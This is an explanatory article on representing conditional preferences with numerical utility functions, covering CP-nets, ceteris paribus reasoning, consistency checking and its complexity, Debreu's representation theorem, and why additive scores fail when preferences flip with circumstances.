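# Representing conditional preferences with numerical utilities: when rankings can reverse

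## What is a conditional preference, and what would it mean for numbers to represent it?

A conditional preference is a preference between values of one attribute of a result, and it holds only when other attributes, or the circumstances, take stated values. For example, someone may prefer white wine with fish and red wine otherwise. Philosophers have studied the logic of preference statements since the 1950s. Computer scientists took up the subject because software often has to choose for people, such as when it recommends products or configures a computer for a buyer. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, point out that users of such software often lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply a detailed preference relation or utility function. These users find it easier to give short conditional statements.

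Programs tend to work with numbers. A utility function gives each possible result a number, so a program can compare two results by comparing their numbers. In *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie and Doyle say that many applications need preferences in this form for computational efficiency. But when a person's statements are converted into numbers, the numbers may put two results in the opposite order to the one the statements imply. To say exactly when that has happened, we need a precise account of what the statements imply and what the numbers have to match.

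In this literature, "conditional" can also describe a preference given that an event has occurred or that some information has arrived. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, treats conditional utility as a direct analogue of conditional probability, and La Mura (2013), in *Expected Utility Networks*, takes a similar approach to the conditional expected utility of plans. Below, the condition is always a value of another attribute or a stated circumstance.

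### Outcomes, orders and utilities

An outcome gives a value to every attribute. If the attributes of a dinner are its soup and its wine, and each has two possible values, there are four outcomes. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 outcomes, and thirty give more than a billion. Nobody can rank that many outcomes by hand, which is why statements about single attributes matter so much.

The notation o ⪰ o′ means that a person finds outcome o at least as good as outcome o′. Strict preference, o ≻ o′, means that o ⪰ o′ holds but o′ ⪰ o does not. Indifference, o ∼ o′, means that both hold. The relation is complete if, for any two outcomes, at least one of o ⪰ o′ and o′ ⪰ o holds. It is transitive if o ⪰ o′ and o′ ⪰ o″ together imply o ⪰ o″. A relation with both properties is a total preorder, which ranks all the outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties. A partial order is transitive but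 need not be complete, so some pairs may be incomparable, meaning that the person's preferences do not rank them either way.

Two outcomes are incomparable for a person when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Indifference means she has compared them and found them equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, some gaps in a person's preferences exist because she has not thought the matter through, and reflection would settle them in one way. Others could be settled in several ways. Still others cannot be settled by any amount of thought, as when someone has to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps are harmless, since a person who knows that she likes one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the other four.

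Transitivity is more controversial than it looks. A drinker offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them. Yet she may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains, in which case her indifference is not transitive. For strict preference, the best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each trade up, can make three trades and end with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument depends on an assumption about how stamps and money combine, which critics have disputed. The theory of conditional preferences set out below assumes that strict preference is transitive, and most of its conclusions follow from that assumption.

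A function u is an ordinal utility for a total preorder if o ≻ o′ holds exactly when u(o) > u(o′). Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all, or applying any other increasing transformation, gives an equally good utility for the same preferences. No increasing transformation can correct a utility that puts two outcomes in the wrong order. This ordinal view goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure and that social scientists should therefore keep to comparisons.

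### "All else being equal"

People state preferences about attributes, while a utility function ranks whole outcomes, so something has to connect the two. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the connection in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001). He recalls saying, while shopping for a living-room table with his wife, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than any square table that does not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on. His remark therefore implies that a round oak table is better than a similar square oak table at the same price, but it implies nothing about how a round pine table compares with a square oak one.

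This is the ceteris paribus ("all else being equal") reading, which leaves open what counts as "all else". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. One could count poison among the things that must be equal, so that poisoned red is never compared with unpoisoned white. Or one could read the phrase as "all else being normal", which excludes the poisoned wine as abnormal. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman took the first approach in 1994. They divided the possibilities into classes whose members are alike in the relevant respects, and ignored comparisons across classes. The models below use a strict form of this approach, directly comparing two outcomes only if they differ in exactly one attribute.

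Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that deals with results described by several attributes, supplies the formal version. Divide the attributes into two groups, X and Y. Then X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y,

x₁y₁ ⪰ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ⪰ x₂y₂.

X is preferentially independent of Y if the ranking of the X-values stays the same whatever the fixed Y-values are. For a buyer who prefers round to square in both oak and pine, shape is preferentially independent of wood. If a diner wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup, wine is not preferentially independent of soup.

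The conditional version needs a third group, Z, which holds the circumstances. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y, given the value z of Z, if for all values of X and Y

x₁y₁z ⪰ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ⪰ x₂y₂z.

If this holds for every z, then X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z. Suppose the dinner also includes a dessert, and the diner's preference between wines depends on the soup but, once the soup is fixed, not on the dessert. Wine is then conditionally preferentially independent of dessert given soup, and the diner can state this preference in two short rules that don't mention dessert.

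Ceteris paribus statements alone can leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose two attributes are preferentially independent of each other, with a₁ better than a₂ and b₁ better than b₂. Then a₁b₁ must rank first and a₂b₂ last, but the statements don't rank a₁b₂ against a₂b₁, because each is better on one attribute. Ranking those two requires knowing how much each improvement is worth, which ceteris paribus statements don't include.

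### CP-nets and the soup-and-wine dinner

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, organises statements of this kind in a directed graph with one node for each attribute. An arrow runs from a parent attribute to a child attribute if the parent's value can change the preference over the child's values. Each attribute also has a table that orders its values for every combination of its parents' values. Given its parents' values, each attribute is conditionally preferentially independent of all the remaining attributes.

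Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the definition with a dinner with two attributes, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is therefore the parent of wine, and the preference tables have three rows in total, one for soup and two for wine.

| Attribute | Circumstance | Order of values |
|---|---|---|
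| Soup | any | fish ≻ vegetable |
| Wine | fish soup | white ≻ red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

To get from these rows to a ranking of whole dinners, one changes a single attribute at a time. A worsening flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks lower, with the rest fixed. As *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015) defines the resulting order, one outcome ranks above another if and only if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first down to the second. The dinner allows four such flips:

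- from fish-white to fish-red, because white is the better wine with fish soup;
- from vegetable-red to vegetable-white, because red is the better wine with vegetable soup;
- from fish-white to vegetable-white, because fish is the better soup and the wine stays white;
- from fish-red to vegetable-red, because fish is the better soup and the wine stays red.

Three of them join into a chain that passes through every dinner:

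fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ vegetable-red ≻ vegetable-white.

Three rows of preferences have produced a total order of four outcomes, which Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The order is total because the diner's preference for wine depends on the soup. If the diner had preferred white wine with either soup, the flips would run from fish-white down to fish-red and to vegetable-white, and from each of those down to vegetable-red. No chain of flips would connect fish-red with vegetable-white, so the pair would be incomparable.

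What a CP-net implies can also be defined without flips. A ranking of all the outcomes satisfies a CP-net if it agrees with every row of every table whenever all else is equal, and the net implies o ≻ o′ if o is above o′ in every ranking that satisfies the net. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for acyclic nets, in which no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself. For the dinner, only one ranking satisfies the net.

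The order makes going against the parent's table worse than going against the child's, though the diner never said this explicitly. Fish-red goes against her preference about wine and vegetable-red goes against her preference about soup, yet fish-red ranks higher. This is because "all else being equal" keeps the colour of the wine fixed, but not whether the wine suits the soup. Her preference for fish soup therefore applies even with red wine, where changing from vegetable to fish soup spoils the match. If a diner would rather have vegetable soup than fish soup when the wine is red, she does not prefer fish soup all else being equal. Her preference about soup depends on the wine, so her net would need arrows in both directions between soup and wine.

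A diner who has no preference between the soups and only wants a matching wine has a worse problem if she draws the arrow from soup to wine. Her tables then make fish-white better than fish-red, fish-red as good as vegetable-red, vegetable-red better than vegetable-white, and vegetable-white as good as fish-white. No ranking satisfies all four comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that an arrow makes the preference over the child variable less important than the preference over its parent, which may not be what the person intends.

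With more attributes, a net can leave pairs of outcomes unranked even when it contains many conditional preferences. Suppose the diner also chooses a main course and prefers meat to fish. She wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and her rules for wine stay the same. There are now eight outcomes and 28 pairs, and the net ranks every pair except meat with vegetable soup and white wine versus fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the preferred main course but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for that soup, while the fish dinner is worse only in its main course. The main course outranks soup and wine individually, but the tables don't determine whether it outweighs both together.

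A person may have a definite opinion about such a pair that the tables cannot record. In *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2013) note that a simple counting argument shows that CP-nets cannot express every total order. For example, two attributes with two values each give four outcomes, which have 24 possible strict rankings, but there are only 16 ways to fill in the two tables, even if each attribute may depend on the other.

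### Two senses of "represent"

The chain through four dinners is easy to find by eye, but in a large net the search can be very long. *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* lists deciding whether one outcome ranks above another as PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method, although the problem is tractable when the net is a tree. A utility function would replace the search with a comparison of two numbers. The requirements on those numbers depend on what "represent" means.

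In the more demanding sense, a utility function u is an exact representation of a preference order when o ⪰ o′ if and only if u(o) ≥ u(o′). *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) uses this rule. Because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other, an exact representation ranks every pair of outcomes. A preference order with incomparable pairs therefore cannot have one.

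The other sense requires only one direction: if o ≻ o′, then u(o) > u(o′). The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this as the form that suits incomplete preferences. A consistent utility is a function that satisfies this condition for every strict preference the statements imply. Contradictory statements, such as the indifferent diner's, have no consistent utility.

The two senses coincide for the four dinners. Every pair is strictly ordered, so a function that gets the strict preferences right ranks every pair correctly, and any four decreasing numbers, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, will do. With the main course added, the senses differ. A consistent utility must still give numbers to the two incomparable dinners, so it either ranks one above the other or makes them equal. Each choice is consistent with what the diner said but goes beyond it, even equality, since she never said the two were equally good.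 Showing that she left the pair unranked requires more than one consistent utility, with the meat dinner higher in some and the fish dinner higher in others. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly wide conditions, the full set of consistent utilities is enough to recover the original partial order.

A score can be inconsistent with the diner's stated preferences by giving equal numbers to two dinners that those preferences rank or, more seriously, by ranking the two in the opposite order, which is called a reversal. Suppose a program scores each of the four dinners by how many of the preferences it violates, with fewer being better. Fish-white violates none, fish-red and vegetable-red violate one each, and vegetable-white violates two. Fish-red and vegetable-red therefore tie, although the diner's statements rank fish-red higher. If the program instead penalizes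 an unsuitable wine more than the less favoured soup, vegetable-red ranks above fish-red, which is a reversal. An incomparable pair can never be reversed, because the stated preferences don't imply an order for it.

The reversed score still puts fish-white first and vegetable-white last, as the diner would, so someone who checked only the program's top recommendation would find nothing wrong. But when the restaurant runs out of white wine, the program wrongly orders her the vegetable soup.

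## When does any utility function fit a set of conditional preferences?

The rules for soup and wine have many consistent utilities, but some sets of conditional preferences have none. For strict preferences over finitely many outcomes, a consistent utility exists exactly when no chain of worsening flips returns to its starting outcome.

### Numbering the outcomes

The preferences form a graph in which each outcome is a point and each worsening flip is an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one. This graph is much larger than the CP-net, which has one node per attribute.

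Suppose a chain of flips runs from o₁ to o₂ and so on to oₖ, and then back to o₁. A consistent utility has to fall at every flip, so

u(o₁) > u(o₂) > … > u(oₖ) > u(o₁).

The number for o₁ would have to be greater than itself, so no consistent utility exists.

If no chain returns to its start, we can construct a consistent utility. A path that follows the arrows down from any outcome can't visit the same outcome twice, and there are only finitely many outcomes, so it ends at an outcome with no worsening flip. We give that outcome the number 1 and remove it. The remaining outcomes still have no cycle, so one of them has no arrow to any other remaining outcome. We give it the number 2, remove it, and continue until every outcome has a number. An outcome gets its number only after everything its arrows point to has one, so each arrow runs from a higher number to a lower one, which makes the numbers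 a consistent utility.

For the soup-and-wine dinner, this procedure assigns 1 to vegetable-white, 2 to vegetable-red, 3 to fish-red and 4 to fish-white. With the main course added, there is a step where either of the two incomparable dinners can be numbered next.

The proof also shows that we can check a proposed score by looking only at single flips, because a score that falls at every flip falls along every chain. Ten two-valued attributes give 5,120 flips, compared with 523,776 pairs of outcomes. Thirty attributes give about 16 billion flips, so even this check is impractical in a large problem. It is therefore useful to have a condition that people can check on the CP-net itself.

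Researchers use two names for the property. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) calls a set of preferences consistent if no outcome ranks above itself. Boutilier and colleagues call a CP-net satisfiable if at least one ranking of all the outcomes satisfies it. The two definitions agree for strict preferences over finitely many outcomes, because the numbering above gives such a ranking.

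### Why acyclic CP-nets always have a consistent utility

Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net is satisfiable, whatever orders its tables contain. They use induction on the number of attributes.

A net with one attribute has one table with a single row, which already ranks the outcomes. Suppose the theorem holds for all acyclic nets with fewer than n attributes, and take an acyclic net with n attributes. Some attribute X has no parents, because a path from child to parent never repeats an attribute and must therefore end. The table for X therefore has a single row, say x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ.

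For each value xᵢ of X, we delete X from the net and keep only the rows of the other tables that apply when X = xᵢ. This leaves an acyclic net with n − 1 attributes, and by assumption some ranking satisfies it. We then stack the k rankings, with every outcome that contains x₁ above every outcome that contains x₂, and so on down to xₖ.

The stacked ranking satisfies the whole net. A worsening flip of X moves an outcome into a lower block. A worsening flip of any other attribute doesn't change X, so the outcome stays in the same block, where the ranking already places the worse outcome lower.

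In the dinner with three attributes, the main course has no parents, so the construction ranks all four meat dinners above all four fish dinners. The meat dinners run, as before, from fish soup with white wine down to vegetable soup with white wine. The best fish dinner has vegetable soup with red wine. The construction therefore places the worst meat dinner directly above the best fish dinner, which is the pair that the diner's tables leave unranked.

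The theorem is useful because a program can check the graph of attributes for a cycle instead of searching through the outcomes. Even with thirty attributes, this check is almost instant.

The theorem assumes that each table gives exactly one order for each combination of parent values. Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues (2006) point out in *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* that a loose collection of statements can break this rule. Suppose a diner says she prefers white wine to red with fish soup, but red to white if the fish soup is spicy. If her first statement is read as holding all else being equal, it covers spicy fish soup too. White is then both better and worse than red with the same bowl of soup, even though the arrows run only from soup and spice to wine. People often state a rule and then an exception, so a program that collects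 such statements has to restrict the rule to the cases outside the exception before it builds the tables.

### When two attributes depend on each other

The inductive proof starts from an attribute with no parents, so it can't start when every attribute has one. The conclusion may still hold, depending on the preference tables. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who chooses between meat and fish and between red and white wine. She prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, and she prefers meat with red wine and fish with white, so each attribute is a parent of the other. The table below compares her preferences with a second set that has the same two arrows but reverses her preferences about the main course.

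| Circumstance | Satisfiable tables | Unsatisfiable tables |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | red ≻ white | red ≻ white |
| Fish | white ≻ red | white ≻ red |
| Red wine | meat ≻ fish | fish ≻ meat |
| White wine | fish ≻ meat | meat ≻ fish |

With the satisfiable tables, every worsening flip leads from a matching dinner to a mismatched one. A utility that assigns 2 to meat-red and fish-white and 1 to the other two dinners is therefore consistent. No acyclic net could produce these preferences, because it would need an attribute with no parents, and this diner has no unconditional preference about either the main course or the wine.

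With the unsatisfiable tables, she wants the wine to suit the food but the food to clash with the wine. Starting from meat-white, she prefers to switch to red given meat, then to fish given red, then to white given fish, and then to meat given white. These four improvements lead back to meat-white, so no utility function fits.

The four dinners form a square whose sides are the four possible flips. The two tables give each side a direction, which makes 16 possible combinations. Only two of these form a cycle, so the other 14 have a consistent utility.

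Researchers disagree about how much cyclic nets matter. Boutilier and colleagues found it difficult to construct intuitively reasonable ones in several domains, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important and people's preferences seldom work like that. They add that merging the attributes in a cycle into a single attribute removes the cycle, though this makes the tables longer. But they mention web-page design as a possible exception, since the best way to present each item can depend on how its neighbours appear. Goldsmith and colleagues consider acyclic nets too limited even for some simple choices. They note that, with two-valued attributes, only an exponentially small share of all rankings fit some acyclic net. If cycles are allowed, every strict ranking fits some net, which one can build by making each attribute depend on all the others and reading the rows of the tables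 from the ranking. The resulting net may still leave many pairs unranked.

### When indifference creates a cycle

The diner who only wanted a matching wine ran into a contradiction when she declared the two soups equally good. Write a and ā for the two soups, and b and b̄ for the wines that match them. In this notation, which Boutilier and colleagues use for the general case, her tables imply

ab ≻ ab̄ ∼ āb̄ ≻ āb ∼ ab.

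If a utility gives equal numbers to equally good outcomes, it would have to fall twice along this chain, stay level twice, and still end at the number where it started, which is impossible. The no-cycle criterion must therefore also cover chains that include steps between equally good outcomes. No such chain may return to its start if at least one step is a strict worsening.

The trouble arises because the diner meant only that she had no favourite soup, but the indifference a ∼ ā is stronger than that. With all else equal, it makes ab exactly as good as āb, although ab is a match and āb is a mismatch. If she leaves the soup row blank instead of declaring a tie, her remaining rules imply only two strict comparisons, and a score of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch fits both. She could also use the satisfiable cyclic tables for two attributes that should match, or merge the two attributes,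 as Boutilier and colleagues suggest.

They also give a rule for using indifference safely in an otherwise acyclic net. If two values of an attribute are equally good, every child of that attribute should have the same table row under both values when its other parents are fixed. For example, a diner can safely be indifferent between two brands of fish soup if her preference among wines doesn't depend on the brand.

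### Why an exact representation needs more

The absence of cycles guarantees a consistent utility but not an exact representation, which requires the preferences to rank every pair of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking is enough for an exact representation. Let u(o) be the number of outcomes that o is at least as good as. If o ≻ o′, then o is at least as good as every outcome that o′ is at least as good as. It is also at least as good as o itself, which o′ is not, so u(o) > u(o′). Equally good outcomes get the same number.

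A utility function cannot always give equal numbers to both options in every unranked pair. A traveller might think a pool, breakfast and parking each improve a hotel, all else being equal, without ranking a hotel with only a pool against one with only breakfast, or against one with breakfast and parking. If both unranked pairs tie, the two hotels with breakfast must get the same number, even though she strictly prefers the one that also has parking. Many utility functions are consistent with her strict preferences, but none represents her preferences exactly, because none of them also gives equal numbers to every unranked pair.

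### How hard consistency is to check

When a net has cycles among its attributes, we have to check whether its tables produce a cycle among the outcomes. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even when every attribute has two values and every table is complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time needed may grow exponentially.

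Their proof uses automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. An action that makes X true when p holds corresponds to the statement "given p, X is better than not-X". A plan corresponds to a chain of improving flips, and a sequence of actions that returns to an earlier state corresponds to a cycle of preferences. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Goldsmith and colleagues extend this result to preferences by splitting complex actions into actions with a single effect, then adding extra attributes to complete the tables.

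They also prove that deciding whether one outcome ranks above another is PSPACE-complete even when the net is consistent, so knowing that a utility function exists doesn't make comparisons easy.

Domshlak and colleagues suggest that a program can sometimes make a recommendation even when the preferences are inconsistent, because it only needs an undominated outcome, meaning one that no other outcome ranks above. Suppose a diner follows the satisfiable tables for meat, fish and wine on the terrace and the unsatisfiable tables indoors, and prefers the terrace. Her indoor dinners form a cycle, so no utility fits all her preferences, but meat with red wine on the terrace is still undominated. Finding undominated outcomes is NP-complete, which is still hard, but good software exists for such problems. The program turns each statement into a constraint, so "given meat, red is better than white"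 becomes "if meat, then red", and any outcome that meets every constraint is undominated. Domshlak and colleagues recommend this approach for online services, where customers may not tolerate the long questioning needed to remove every contradiction.

### Wilson's richer conditional statements

Some preferences also include a judgment of importance. A traveller might prefer a direct flight for a work trip, whatever the fare, and a low fare for a holiday, whatever the number of stops. A CP-net can't express these preferences because they compare flights that differ in more than one attribute. Wilson's *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements* introduced a logic that can. Each statement has a condition, a preference between two values of one attribute, and a set of less important attributes that may take any values. If that set is empty, the statement is an ordinary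 CP-net preference.

Adding importance makes cycles more likely, since one statement can now compare outcomes that differ in several attributes. *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* (Wilson, 2011) derives several conditions that guarantee consistency. *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time* (Rauer, Basu and Honavar) describes the least demanding of these in terms of a decision tree that fixes one attribute at a time. Better values go to the left at each branching point, so the complete outcomes at the ends of the branches are ranked from best on the left to worst on the right. The statements are consistent if some tree's ranking satisfies all of them.

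The tree generalizes the inductive proof for acyclic nets because different branches can take the attributes in different orders. The traveller's tree starts with the purpose of the trip. The work branch then fixes the number of stops before the fare, and the holiday branch fixes the fare before the number of stops. One of her statements makes stops more important than fare and another makes fare more important than stops, so a test that ignored the purpose of the trip would find a cycle, even though the two statements never apply to the same trip.

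Wilson's conditions don't cover every consistent set of preferences. The diner who wants meat with red wine and fish with white has consistent preferences, as the scores of 2 and 1 showed, but no such tree exists for her. If the tree starts with the main course, her preference given red wine requires meat on the left, while her preference given white wine requires fish on the left. Starting with the wine causes the same conflict.

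The conditions are also hard to check. According to Rauer and colleagues, the tests are coNP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For two-valued attributes, they give a condition that a program can check in polynomial time. For each arrow from a parent to a child, the program counts how many of the parent's values appear as conditions in statements about the child. It deletes the arrow if the count is one, unless the arrow also records a difference in importance. If no cycle remains, and no two statements directly contradict each other about one attribute, the set is consistent.

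Deleting these arrows is safe because a preference stated for only one value of the parent doesn't conflict with anything stated for the other values, so the ranking can apply it to all of them. Suppose someone prefers a₁ to a₂ given b₁, and prefers b₁ to b₂ given a₂. Each attribute depends on the other, but both arrows have a count of one, so the set passes. In an ordinary CP-net with complete tables, every value of a parent appears in a condition, so all the arrows remain and the test of Rauer and colleagues accepts no more sets than the simple check for cycles. Their test helps when people have stated only some of their preferences.

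### Infinitely many outcomes

Attributes such as price, weight or time can take infinitely many values, and the numbering procedure then fails because there may be no lowest outcome to start from. If the outcomes at least form a list z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, a different construction works. Give zₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that all the weights together come to no more than 1, and define

u(x) = (total weight of outcomes worse than x) − (total weight of outcomes better than x).

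If x ≻ y, then y and everything worse than y are worse than x, and everything better than x is also better than y. Therefore u(x) > u(y), and preferences without cycles again have a consistent utility.

The points on a line or a plane are too numerous to list. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that a utility function can represent a complete and transitive ranking of such a set if and only if there is a countable set Z of outcomes, meaning one whose members can be listed, such that whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ⪰ z ⪰ y. The same formula then works with weights on the members of Z alone, because at least one member lies between x and y and raises the number for x above the number for y. If the outcomes are quantities of money and more is better, Z can be the set of fractions, because there is a fraction between any two different quantities.

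A lexicographic ranking of the plane fails Debreu's condition. Suppose a buyer wants the safest possible car and considers comfort only when two cars are equally safe, where safety s can be any real number and comfort any number from 0 to 1. If some utility u fits her preferences, then u(s, 1) > u(s, 0) for every s, because she prefers the more comfortable of two equally safe cars. This leaves a gap between the two numbers. If s > t, then u(s, 0) > u(t, 1), so the gaps for different levels of safety do not overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, and different gaps contain different fractions, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so no utility fits her preferences.

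This argument used only the requirement that a better car gets a higher number, so the buyer doesn't even have a consistent utility. Her preferences contain no cycle, so the no-cycle criterion is not sufficient once the outcomes are too numerous to list. She could state her preferences in Wilson's language with a single priority, that more safety is better whatever the comfort. If a computer stores safety and comfort to a fixed number of decimal places, there are finitely many possible cars and a utility exists again, though it must fit the whole range of comfort into the smallest step in safety.

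Debreu also showed that continuous preferences on the plane, and on many other spaces, have a continuous utility. Continuity means that if each car in a converging sequence is at least as good as some fixed car, then so is the limit of the sequence. The buyer's preferences are not continuous. Cars with comfort 0 and safety 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on are all better than a car with comfort 1 and safety 1, but their limit, with comfort 0 and safety 1, is worse.

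### Preferences that depend on information

Debreu's theorem applies only to complete rankings. Drapeau and Jamneshan (2014), in *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations*, extend it to cases where a person can't yet rank two options because she lacks information. Here the condition is an event rather than the value of another attribute. In their example, a person is choosing between a walk and a museum visit on a Sunday one month away. She prefers the walk if it is sunny and the museum otherwise, so without a forecast she can't rank the two.

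Earlier theories usually gave such a person a separate complete ranking for every event. If the information arrives in five yes-or-no steps, that would require 4,294,967,296 rankings. Drapeau and Jamneshan use one incomplete ranking with three conditions on how it relates to events:

- a preference that holds given some event also holds given any more specific event;
- a preference that holds given each of two events also holds given that at least one of them occurs;
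- for any two options that she doesn't find equally good, there is some possible event, perhaps a very specific one, given which she strictly prefers one of them.

Together with transitivity, these conditions imply that for any two options, the possible circumstances divide into those where the first is better, those where the second is better, and those where they are equally good. Each option then has a utility for each circumstance. The walk could have utility 1 if it is sunny and 0 otherwise, and the museum 0 if it is sunny and 1 otherwise. One option is at least as good as another if and only if its utility is at least as high in every circumstance, apart from circumstances with probability zero. Neither the walk nor the museum is at least as good as the other. But the plan to walk if it is sunny and visit the museum otherwise has utility 1 in both cases, so it ranks above the walk and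 the museum.

Drapeau and Jamneshan prove that a representation of this kind exists exactly when the options satisfy a conditional version of Debreu's requirement, in which the members of the countable set may also vary with the circumstances. If no further information is to come, the ranking is complete and the theorem reduces to Debreu's.

Unlike a single number per option, this represents incomplete preferences exactly, because two lists of numbers can be incomparable. However, it covers only gaps that further information would close. A person who knows every relevant fact and still can't rank two options violates the third condition. The numbers can also be compared only within one circumstance, since applying any increasing transformation to the sunny-day numbers alone leaves the represented preferences unchanged. If the circumstance is the soup instead of the weather, such a utility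 can rank the wines for each soup, but it can't rank a fish-soup dinner against a vegetable-soup dinner.

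## Why does a sum of separate attribute scores fail when a preference flips with circumstances?

An additive score gives every value of every attribute its own number and adds up the numbers for the values an outcome contains. A shopper's scorecard with so many points for screen size and so many for battery life works this way. For the soup-and-wine dinner, the score would be u(soup, wine) = s(soup) + w(wine), and no choice of numbers fits the diner's preferences:

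- with fish soup she prefers white, so s(fish) + w(white) > s(fish) + w(red), which means w(white) > w(red);
- with vegetable soup she prefers red, so s(vegetable) + w(red) > s(vegetable) + w(white), which means w(red) > w(white).

The soup's score cancels in both lines, so changing it can't help. Adding more attributes can't help either, because their scores cancel too. Multiplying positive scores instead of adding them also fails, because the logarithm of the product is a sum that gives the same ranking.

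### How many comparisons go wrong

Suppose an attribute has two values, x₁ and x₂, and call each combination of the other attributes' values a context. Suppose also that x₁ is better in a share p of the contexts and x₂ is better in the rest. Replacing x₂ with x₁ changes an additive score by the same amount in every context. If that change is positive, the score ranks the two values wrongly in a share 1 − p of the contexts; if it is negative, in a share p; and if it is zero, the score ties them in every context. The score therefore misranks or ties the two values in at least a share min(p, 1 − p) of the contexts.

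With ten two-valued attributes, the wine choice has 512 contexts. If the diner wants white with fish soup and red otherwise, she prefers white in half of them (p = 1/2), and any additive score reverses at least 256 comparisons. If she wants white only when the soup and the main course are both fish, p is 1/4. A score that always ranks red higher then reverses 128 comparisons, the minimum for any additive score, because she prefers red in most contexts.

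If preferences over the other nine attributes never reverse, these 256 or 128 reversals are only 5% or 2.5% of the 5,120 single flips in the whole problem. Those percentages understate the error for a diner who always orders vegetable soup, because a score that favours white gets her wine wrong every time. The contexts also need to be weighted by how often they occur. If nine diners in ten order fish soup, a score that favours white is wrong for one in ten.

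Some wrong comparisons matter more than others. In the two-attribute dinner example, giving 2 points to fish soup and 1 to white wine reverses the order of only the two worst dinners. Giving the 1 point to red wine instead reverses the two best, so the program recommends the wrong dinner even when every dinner is available.

When an attribute has more than two values, an additive score can make more errors than the pairwise calculation suggests. Suppose a diner ranks white, rosé and red in that order with one soup, rosé, red and white with a second, and red, white and rosé with a third. For each pair of wines, one soup reverses the preference that holds with the other two, which suggests three errors in nine comparisons. But the majority preferences are white over rosé, rosé over red, and red over white. No single ranking can match all three, so the best additive score makes four errors.

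### When the importance of an attribute depends on circumstances

An additive score can fail even if no single attribute's order ever flips. In *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006) describe a traveller who always prefers a shorter journey and a better airline, all else being equal. She cares more about the length of the journey than the airline if she has to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

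Let α be the points an additive score gives for the shorter journey and β the points for the better airline. Before a talk, she prefers a short journey on the worse airline to a long journey on the better one, so α > β. Without a talk, she prefers the long journey on the better airline, so β > α. An additive score uses the same α and β in both cases, so it cannot represent both preferences. Checking only single flips, which is enough for a CP-net, would not reveal this conflict, because any positive α and β rank all of those pairs correctly.

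Brafman and colleagues extended CP-nets to record such statements. Their TCP-nets, or tradeoffs-enhanced CP-nets, add an arrow from one attribute to another if the first is always more important. If the relative importance of two attributes depends on other attributes, an undirected line joins the two, with a table showing which matters more in each circumstance. Formally, X is more important than Y in circumstance z if, for all values w of the remaining attributes and any two values yₐ and y_b of Y,

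x₁yₐzw ≻ x₂y_bzw whenever x₁ is better than x₂ given z and w.

Any improvement in X therefore outweighs any loss in Y. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strong for attributes with many values. A traveller might accept her second-choice airline to get a better departure time, but not her tenth.

Their longer example concerns a smoker flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. On day flights he prefers a stopover to a direct flight and business class to economy, whichever airline he uses. On KLM the stopover matters more to him than business class, because he likes the casino at Amsterdam's airport and thinks KLM's business class is poor value. On British Airways business class matters more, because he finds it hard to smoke at Heathrow. On KLM he would therefore choose economy with a stopover over business class on a direct flight, and on British Airways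 he would choose the reverse.

Merging stopover and class gives a single attribute with four values, whose preference order changes with the airline. On day flights, stopover and class are each preferentially independent of the airline, but the pair is not. An additive score requires this independence for groups of attributes as well as for single ones.

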